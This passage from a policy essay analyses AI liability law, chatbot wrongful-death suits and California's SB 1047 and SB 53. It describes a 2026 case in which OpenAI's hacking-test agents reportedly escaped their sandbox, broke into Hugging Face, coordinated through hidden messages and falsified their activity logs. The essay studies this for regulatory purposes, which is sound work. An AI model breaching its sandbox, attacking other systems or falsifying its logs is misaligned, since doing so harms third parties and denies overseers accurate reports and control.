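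Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by between 10% and 60%, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these figures don't separate the effect of the rules from that of other changes. Still, the figures are some evidence that a planning duty can do some good even when many of the plans are poor. This is less reassuring for catastrophic risks, where a single bad plan could be enough to cause a disaster.

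### Applying the approach to AI

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI companies, like companies in hazardous industries, should have to identify how their systems could fail, take precautions, monitor the results and keep improving, because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for fixed rules. For example, a ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from discriminating by using postcodes that correlate with race. A regulator could also require red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

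Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona at night in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not classify her correctly. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. They accept fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to give a crisis hotline number to someone who asks about self-harm. They also warn that without audits, companies may "go through the motions".

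The case for making frontier developers write their own safety plans is strong, because their technology changes quickly and a regulator cannot easily measure the risk of a catastrophe. The variety of AI systems is a weaker argument for frontier developers than for AI developers in general, because frontier developers build broadly similar models by similar methods.

Approving plans in advance is also practical because there are so few companies to regulate. Coglianese and Lazer note that Canada approved fish processors' plans before use, while the American regulator, which had less money, did not. HSE handled 320 offshore installations when the safety case rules changed in 2015. There are far fewer frontier developers, though each might release several models a year. Developers already write safety frameworks, so the main change would be giving a regulator the power to reject them.

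That regulator would need staff who, unlike the meat inspectors, could judge whether a plan was sound. It would also have less evidence than HSE does. Offshore engineers have decades of data on how often valves leak and pipes corrode, yet some managers in the 1995 evaluation still doubted the resulting risk figures. Nobody has comparable data on how often an advanced model will deceive its developer, so a precise estimate of that risk in an AI safety case should make a regulator more suspicious.

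## Lawsuits against AI developers

No American statute requires a developer to get a safety case accepted before it releases a model, so people hurt by AI depend mainly on the courts. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls negligence the only form of liability that clearly applies to developers. Some claimants argue that an AI model is a product, which could let them win without proving negligence. State courts have not clearly settled whether software counts as a product.

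### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant in negligence has to show duty, breach, causation and actual harm, and also that her injury was foreseeable and of a kind that the law compensates.

A duty of care is fairly easy to establish for physical injuries but much harder for other losses. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and a chatbot that causes a child severe distress by talking to her sexually. Neither victim could normally recover compensation from anyone, because negligence law covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. He calls this gap a "remedial black hole".

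Ramakrishnan wants courts to require developers to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or serious wrongs if a person did them. He finds some support in a 2023 case in which New York's highest court let fraud victims sue the investment bank that employed the fraudster. The court stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that the employee was likely to commit fraud. Developers have already seen their models deceive people in tests, so they would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen fraud by a model.

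English law may be less helpful to claimants. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, will often owe no duty of care for uses they could not foresee. However, almost any use is unforeseeable if a court describes it in enough detail. A woman suing over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. But OpenAI could certainly have foreseen that some users would ask for help with violence.

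*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines this problem for AI agents that act with little or no supervision. In one example, an agent that controls household appliances turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep, and something nearby catches fire and burns the resident. The resident's lawyer would say that an agent in charge of a stove could obviously hurt someone, while the developer's lawyer would describe the exact chain of events and say that nobody could have predicted it.

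American courts may consider foreseeability at three stages: when they decide whether the developer owed a duty, whether it was careless, and whether the injury was too remote from the carelessness. Abungu would relax the test mainly at the first stage, where a judge can end the case before a jury hears it. Under this proposal, courts would accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. They would still examine the facts closely at the later stages, so a developer would not have to pay for every freak accident.

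Abungu justifies this by arguing that AI systems are unpredictable because developers put performance ahead of building systems that people can understand and control. The argument is convincing when applied to the decision to let a system act unsupervised, but weaker when applied to the system's inner workings, because nobody knows how to build an equally capable model whose reasoning people can fully follow. Still, a developer that can't predict what its model will do decides whether to release it, which may be enough to support Abungu's conclusion.

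Carelessness is hard to prove because developers hold most of the evidence and employ most of the experts. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. Testers also rely on developers for access to models, so they have good reason not to testify against developers. He proposes that if a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the jury should be allowed to infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. The developer could still argue that it had been careful.

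Causation is also hard to prove, because a claimant may be unable to show that running a skipped safety test would have led the developer to fix or withhold the model. Weil considers this a serious obstacle, but Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard possibly five hours or more before anyone missed him. The court awarded full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

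That leniency doesn't help a claimant who can't identify the model. Identifying it is hardest when a criminal has run a downloaded model on his own computer, because the developer has no record of what he did. In the chatbot death cases, by contrast, the families usually have records of the conversations.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed an intense emotional bond with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the service, Character Technologies, and Google, which had licensed Character Technologies' technology. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. She argued that Character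 Technologies had made its chatbots seem human without adequate safeguards, and that this contributed to her son's decline.

In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. The companies had argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment, but the judge was not prepared to accept that so early in the case. She also let Garcia pursue product liability claims based on the app's design.

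Garcia's claims never went to trial. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The families avoided years of litigation, but other developers learned very little about what the law requires of them, because the judge had ruled only that Garcia's case could continue and had not decided whether Character Technologies had been careless.

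The company began changing its service long before the settlement. When Garcia sued, it announced that it would warn users after an hour in a conversation and make changes to reduce the sensitive content that minors saw. It introduced a separate model for teenagers that December. In November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

That last step was by far the most drastic, and it came 13 months after Garcia sued. The company attributed it partly to news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuit helped to produce both, so it probably contributed to the decision, but the threat of damages was only one of several pressures on the company.

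### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They also alleged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat a Google release by one day, and that this had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI disputed that it had been careless, saying that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also disputed causation, saying that Adam had a mental illness before he used ChatGPT. A jury might find that OpenAI rushed its tests and still doubt that better tests would have saved him.

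Several other families have tried to avoid arguing about what a careful developer would do. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, four of the early lawsuits against OpenAI rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately encourage or help someone to commit suicide. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness. The California law punishes deliberate acts, so the families may find it hard to apply to a chatbot.

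In January 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate the California cases, including the Raines', so that one court could manage them. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases, which the judge put on hold until the courts assigned a trial judge. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI also faces a federal lawsuit over two deaths. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a judge refused to pause that lawsuit while the state cases continued.

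KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* says the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. More than a year after the Raines sued, their case has produced accusations and procedural orders but no finding on whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

OpenAI acted much faster than the courts. In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, it introduced controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager couldn't use ChatGPT, and get an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. It later began estimating users' ages so it could apply stricter rules to minors.

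The speed of these changes is some evidence that liability works even when nobody has won a case. But that September, the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and Garcia and Adam's father testified to the Senate. California passed a law on such chatbots that autumn. A company facing all of this might have made the same changes without a lawsuit.

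There is also little public evidence about whether the changes prevented any deaths. The changes dealt mainly with the harm that had led to the lawsuits, as economic theory would predict. Fear of similar claims gives developers a reason to protect suicidal teenagers, but much less reason to prevent disasters of a kind that nobody has yet sued over.

### What is left for claimants when a developer fails

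Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put substantially all its assets up for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was still facing lawsuits over suicide and self-harm by children, as well as investigations by American states and foreign regulators. The lawsuits and investigations may not have been the main cause of the bankruptcy, but the sale shows that claimants may find little money when a developer fails.

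Character.ai reports in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bidder offered just over $32 million for its app, brand and AI models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to use some of the company's intellectual property. The bankruptcy court still has to approve both deals, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

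The bids total about $52 million. That money normally goes first to the costs of the bankruptcy and to any lenders with security over the company's assets. People with injury claims then share what remains with other ordinary creditors. Buyers in this kind of sale also usually take the assets free of old claims, so a family generally can't sue the new owner over something that happened before the sale.

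Suppose ten families each won a $20 million jury award, but the company had only $40 million left for them after paying creditors with higher priority. Each family would receive $4 million. That might still be a large sum for a family, but the company would have paid for only a fifth of the harm.

Character.AI had far more money in 2024, when Google paid it about $2.7 billion for a licence to its technology, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). Press reports at the time said that much of the money went to buy out investors. A developer can therefore become judgment-proof, or unable to pay damages, by paying its owners before claims are brought. Garcia had also sued Google, which could afford to pay damages. A regulator that could fine Character.AI early, or make it buy insurance, would have had a better chance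 of reaching the money than a later lawsuit.

OpenAI is much richer than Character Technologies and could afford large awards to all 33 sets of claimants, but its money might not cover the claims after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan adds that the prospect of ruin could make a developer more dangerous. Owners who expect a claim that their company can't pay have little left to lose, so they may rush out a risky but profitable model in the hope of saving the business. A fine or an award large enough to bankrupt the company could have the same effect, so a regulator would also need the power to stop the release.

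### Whether courts are ready

In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, accepts that lawsuits like Garcia's are warranted but argues that courts should not become the main regulators of AI. Judges without technical expertise could shape the technology in ways they did not intend, while people are still working out what safe practice is. He expects state governments to struggle too. Dozens of different state laws would favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and could encourage box-ticking, which he calls "accountability theatre". Frazier wants Congress to set national rules.

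Weil replied that officials' lack of expertise is a reason to prefer liability. He relies on Shavell's point about information, arguing that liability leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who know their models best. He also argues that states' liability rules are already similar, so companies wouldn't have to follow dozens of different requirements.

This answers Frazier well if liability is strict, because the court then only has to decide whether the model caused the harm. Under negligence, judges and juries also have to decide whether the developer's precautions were reasonable, the kind of question that worries Frazier. American courts answer such questions about drugs and cars, but those industries have long-established tests and many outside experts. The chatbot cases suggest a more ordinary problem, that courts are slow and parties settle. Neither case has yet given developers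 a standard they can follow.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because negligence gives a company that couldn't pay for a disaster a stronger reason to be careful, as Shavell showed. He adds that under negligence, a developer's lawyers could argue for better testing because it might protect the company from liability. He also worries that strict liability would make developers withhold useful models, since they would pay for all the misuse but receive only part of the benefit.

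He rejects Weil's prediction that courts would ask only narrow questions about a developer's care. For other products, courts already ask whether the company should have sold them at all. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company is careless if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no developer that had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers said they had been careful, as OpenAI did in *Raine*.

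Ramakrishnan is probably right that a court could find a developer careless for releasing a dangerous model. It is less certain that a court would, particularly if millions of people find the model useful. Carelessness is easier to establish for a drug that is too harmful for anyone than for a chatbot that helps most users and endangers a few.

### Why liability can discourage safety research

Ramakrishnan's most important criticism of both negligence and strict liability is that a company investigating whether its product is dangerous may create the evidence victims need to sue it. The findings can help prove that the product caused the harm. They can also show that the company knew about the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages.

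Suppose a developer is considering a $1 million study of whether a chatbot already in use harms vulnerable people. The study has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw. Fixing the flaw would save $50 million in future claims, but the findings would raise what the company has to pay for past injuries from $10 million to $100 million.

| Effect of the study | Expected value to the developer |
|---|---|
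| Future claims avoided (20% × $50 million) | +$10 million |
| Extra liability for past injuries (20% × $90 million) | −$18 million |
| Cost of the study | −$1 million |
| Net result | −$9 million |

The developer would rather not know the study's results. If it ran the same study before releasing the chatbot, there would be no past injuries to pay for, and the study would be worth $9 million to it. Liability is therefore most likely to discourage research into products that people are already using. It can also discourage research before release if the company expects to release the product whatever the results are. Even Weil's proposed punitive damages for near misses would give developers a reason not to record near misses.

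Lawsuits can also counter this effect by revealing what a company knew. The Raines' claim about the shortened safety tests, for example, would have attracted less attention outside a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan cites research in which lawyers' investigations helped to start car recalls, and other studies in which damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it had to pay. But a lawsuit can only uncover research that has been done. Society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover what their models can do, so it would lose a great deal if they stopped doing this research.

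Strict liability would still give a developer a reason to avoid keeping evidence that its model caused an injury. Such evidence might cost the developer even more than under negligence, because it could no longer escape liability by showing that it had been careful. A developer might even prefer to let people download its model freely, since it would then keep no logs that could connect the model to a crime. Under negligence, a jury could at least hold that choice against the developer.

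Legislators could change these incentives by making developers pay more when they fail to look for harms. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a company harms someone without having tried to discover and disclose such harms, or without having hired independent experts to investigate them. He also suggests that directors who had not hired such experts could be personally liable after a catastrophe. These ideas are sensible, but they all depend on somebody winning a lawsuit first. He concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate risks, and let independent people check that they do it properly.

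Ramakrishnan has changed his mind. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI because detailed regulation might be premature before highly dangerous capabilities appeared. He now says that such capabilities are appearing.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* puts more weight on remedies after harm, which it considers essential because nobody can list every risk in advance. But it warns that national liability systems handle cross-border harms badly. If a company in South-East Asia built a medical chatbot on a free American model, for example, the American developer's responsibility for bad advice would be unclear. Lawsuits may be possible where the developer is based, as the Lebanese family's case in San Francisco shows, but few victims abroad can bring one.

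The two positions are compatible. Unpredictability is a reason to keep liability, but it also makes research before release more valuable, and Ramakrishnan has shown why liability alone may produce too little of that research.

### Attempts to make claims easier

Several American proposals would strengthen liability. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published two model bills to do this. California already bars defendants from denying responsibility on the grounds that an AI system acted autonomously, but claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

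A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which Weil helped to design, goes further. If an AI system injured someone who wasn't using it, the developer could be liable even if it had been careful. The claimant would have to show that the system's conduct would have been a legal wrong if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill would cover much of Ramakrishnan's black hole, including an AI agent that decides to make money by stealing strangers' identities. It would do less about misuse, because a criminal who asks for a computer worm intends the result.

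The European Union tried to change both main types of liability. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people suing for negligence by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's negligence caused what its system did, unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims still depend on each country's law.

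The new Product Liability Directive remains in place and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

| Rule | Status | What the claimant must show | Help with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| American negligence law | In force | Duty, carelessness, causation and damage | Varies between courts |
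| Rhode Island bill | Proposed in 2025 | Conduct by the AI that would be a wrong if a person did it, and an innocent user | The court can presume that the AI had the necessary state of mind |
| AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Carelessness and damage | Disclosure, and a presumption about causation |
| Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | A defect, causation and damage | Disclosure, and presumptions about defects and causation |

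European courts will be able to order a developer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that its product was defective if it refuses. They will also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for American negligence cases. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effects, the claimant may only have to show that they are likely.

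The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a family like the Raines could use it. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the customer defrauded by an AI sales agent. It also does not cover damage a model causes while the developer is still using it internally, because the developer has not yet put it on the market.

Developers will also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, although member states can restrict this defence. This could matter a great deal for AI because new kinds of failure often surprise the whole field. A developer would have trouble using the defence if a competitor had already found the same flaw, but it might defeat claims by the first victims of a new one.

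Courts must also presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A duty to prevent harm can therefore help a claimant even if the regulator never enforced it, as long as the duty is specific enough for her to show that the developer broke it.

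## California's AI safety laws and the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face

California's legislature has passed two bills that would make frontier developers guard against catastrophes in advance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter one, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. State officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The incident is the first serious test of SB 53, and it gives a rough idea of what SB 1047 might have added.

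### The veto and the compromise

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Newsom's veto message, in which he argued that a law covering only the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security".

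Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group favoured third-party assessments, and an earlier version of SB 53 required yearly audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The delay was meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law requires no audits.

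Legislators weakened the bill in other ways too. According to a later California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and made assessments of models that companies use internally confidential. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that the changes followed lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the amended bill in September 2025. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as a way to protect the public without holding back innovation.

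Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### The two laws compared

The table below compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with SB 53. The text of SB 53 comes from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws.

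| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Content of the safety plan | Enough to satisfy the duty of care, and specific enough for an outsider to check | The developer's approach to ten subjects |
| Releasing a model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a report |
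| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut its models down promptly | No requirement |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Both laws are about disasters. SB 1047 defined critical harms mainly as mass casualties, or as at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model commits with little supervision. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

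SB 1047's central duty, to take reasonable care, resembles the duty in negligence law, but the attorney general could have enforced it before a catastrophe. In deciding whether a developer had met this duty, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with competitors' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Under the bill, these factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a good plan would not have been a complete defence.

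The bill's fines were less purely preventive than SB 53's. The attorney general could have sought a court order over any violation, but the large fines applied only if the violation hurt someone, led to property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined even if it endangered no one, though the fine is tiny.

The imaginary developer with $30 billion in assets would run its $200 million safety programme only if it expected to pay more than $125 million for skipping it. SB 53's maximum fine is less than 1% of that. If the computing for the developer's model had cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. Even if a fine were guaranteed, the maximum for a first violation would have been slightly too small, so the power to seek a court order would probably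 have mattered more.

SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and publish basic information about each new model, but its fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

### How SB 53 lets developers write their own rules

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to subjects such as dangerous capabilities, precautions, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model internally. The law doesn't say how dangerous a capability has to be before the developer must act, or what it must then do. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, says in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

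Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test each of its six releases a year, then skips two of the tests. It has broken its framework twice and could owe $2 million. A competitor promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate, and never arranges any. If it can show that it considered testing, it probably owes nothing, although it did less to protect the public. The law therefore gives a cautious developer a reason to remove specific promises from its framework.

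Developers can also weaken a framework later. They have to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, but nobody has to approve the justification. KQED cites a recent Future of Life Institute report that found OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels.

SB 53 bars a developer from omitting required subjects from its safety framework, ignoring that framework or making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects employees who work on serious risks from being fired for reporting violations to the attorney general. These provisions make a developer's voluntary promises binding, which is useful if the promises are adequate.

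It is reasonable to let companies write their own safety plans, as the operators of oil platforms do. But a regulator has to accept those operators' safety cases, while a frontier developer only has to publish its framework. SB 1047 would not have required approval either, but it would have given the attorney general an outside standard for judging the plan.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said the agents had reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test.

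Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then made it public on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, investigate. According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

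OpenAI restricted the researchers to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides very little evidence about whether OpenAI was careless.

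SB 1047 would have given auditors the right to see unredacted documents and required them to record any violations. OpenAI would still have chosen and presumably paid its auditor, but it could not have excluded its own conduct from the audit.

### Why the state did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

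1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

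The first three definitions clearly don't fit, because nobody died or was injured and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but that isn't enough under the third definition.

The fourth is much closer. Agents that falsify their logs are deceiving their developer, and hundreds of agents attacking a company without human direction arguably show a higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED reported that it does. A court could reasonably decide that OpenAI should have reported the incident. But state officials read the law differently, and it is hard to blame a developer for sharing their reading.

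A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible, since a stolen laptop, for example, does not threaten a catastrophe. But the law's definitions also exclude most near misses, which are the best available warning of disasters too rare to produce useful statistics. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their agents entered other organisations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

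### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly. It would have required a developer to report an incident that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. Both descriptions fit the break-in. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the bill would have covered the break-in because there were several ways to trigger the reporting duty.

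He is probably right, but OpenAI could have argued that the break-in revealed an existing danger without raising it, or that reading five datasets falls far short of causing $500 million of damage. The reply to the first argument is that agents with hacking skills are more dangerous loose on the internet than in a sandbox.

The bill would have required a developer to assess a model's dangers before using it for anything other than training or "reasonable evaluation", so this duty might not have applied to OpenAI's tests. The duties to have a safety plan, take reasonable care, be able to shut the model down and report incidents had no such exemption.

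| Events in 2026 | SB 53 | SB 1047, had it been law | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | Follow the company's own framework | Take reasonable care and be able to shut models down | A financial reason to be careful |
| May: OpenAI notices irregular activity | Report only if it meets one of the four definitions | Report within 72 hours if it raised the risk of critical harm | A claim only if someone has suffered harm |
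| July: the break-in | No report due, according to the state | Report within 72 hours, with a fine possible | Hugging Face or the state might sue |
| November | A fine possible if OpenAI broke its framework | The same powers as in July | The state sues |

A report would have been most valuable in May, when it could have given the attorney general about two months to ask questions before the attack. A faster deadline in July would have given the state little information that it didn't soon get anyway, because OpenAI made the break-in public five days after Hugging Face did. The 72 hours would have started once OpenAI had enough information to reasonably believe an incident had happened, so it could not have delayed reporting simply by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. However, it is unclear from public accounts whether the activity in May was serious enough to trigger the duty.

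The other provisions might have done less. The ability to shut down a model helps only if the developer knows something is wrong, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The first yearly audit had no set due date in 2026, so it could have come after July. A court could have fined OpenAI only if it found that the company had broken the law, for example by failing to take reasonable care against a critical harm. A critical harm is much worse than what happened to Hugging Face.

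Supporters of SB 1047 tend to be more confident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have moved state policy forward by about two years. Two members of Congress who opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law.

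### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws that are much older than frontier AI. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with rights the community shares.

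The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies while telling the public that its safeguards were robust. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

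According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right, OpenAI had not disclosed about two-thirds of the incidents, though some may have been trivial. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

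OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying when agents act against its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

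The first part of that reply is a fair complaint about unequal treatment but a weak defence, because if every developer struggles to control its agents, each has more reason to test them behind stronger barriers.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the practices and pay $2,500 for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court might instead count each customer misled by a false statement, or use another method. But it would have to find 50,000 violations for the penalties to reach the $125 million that would change the imaginary developer's decision. The court order and the claim on profits are therefore the parts of the lawsuit most likely to affect OpenAI's conduct.

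The case shows that enforcement after harm can uncover new information but can also come too late. Bonta's office sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September, and its investigation produced a figure that had not been disclosed under SB 53. But the subpoena came more than two months after the break-in and at least about four months after the first irregular activity, and a final ruling could take years.

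The claim that OpenAI misled the public also gives developers a reason to say nothing about their safeguards, since a silent company cannot be caught exaggerating. SB 53 helps counter this incentive by requiring large developers to publish what they do and forbidding them to misrepresent it. A prevention duty can therefore produce statements that plaintiffs can use in a later lawsuit, even if the duty is too weak to prevent the harm.

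### Whether OpenAI followed its own framework

SB 53 mainly requires developers to keep their promises, and the Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has violated that requirement at least three times. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, a document the law requires. The company said it would assess each new model for the risks of hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and place the model in one of three tiers for each risk.

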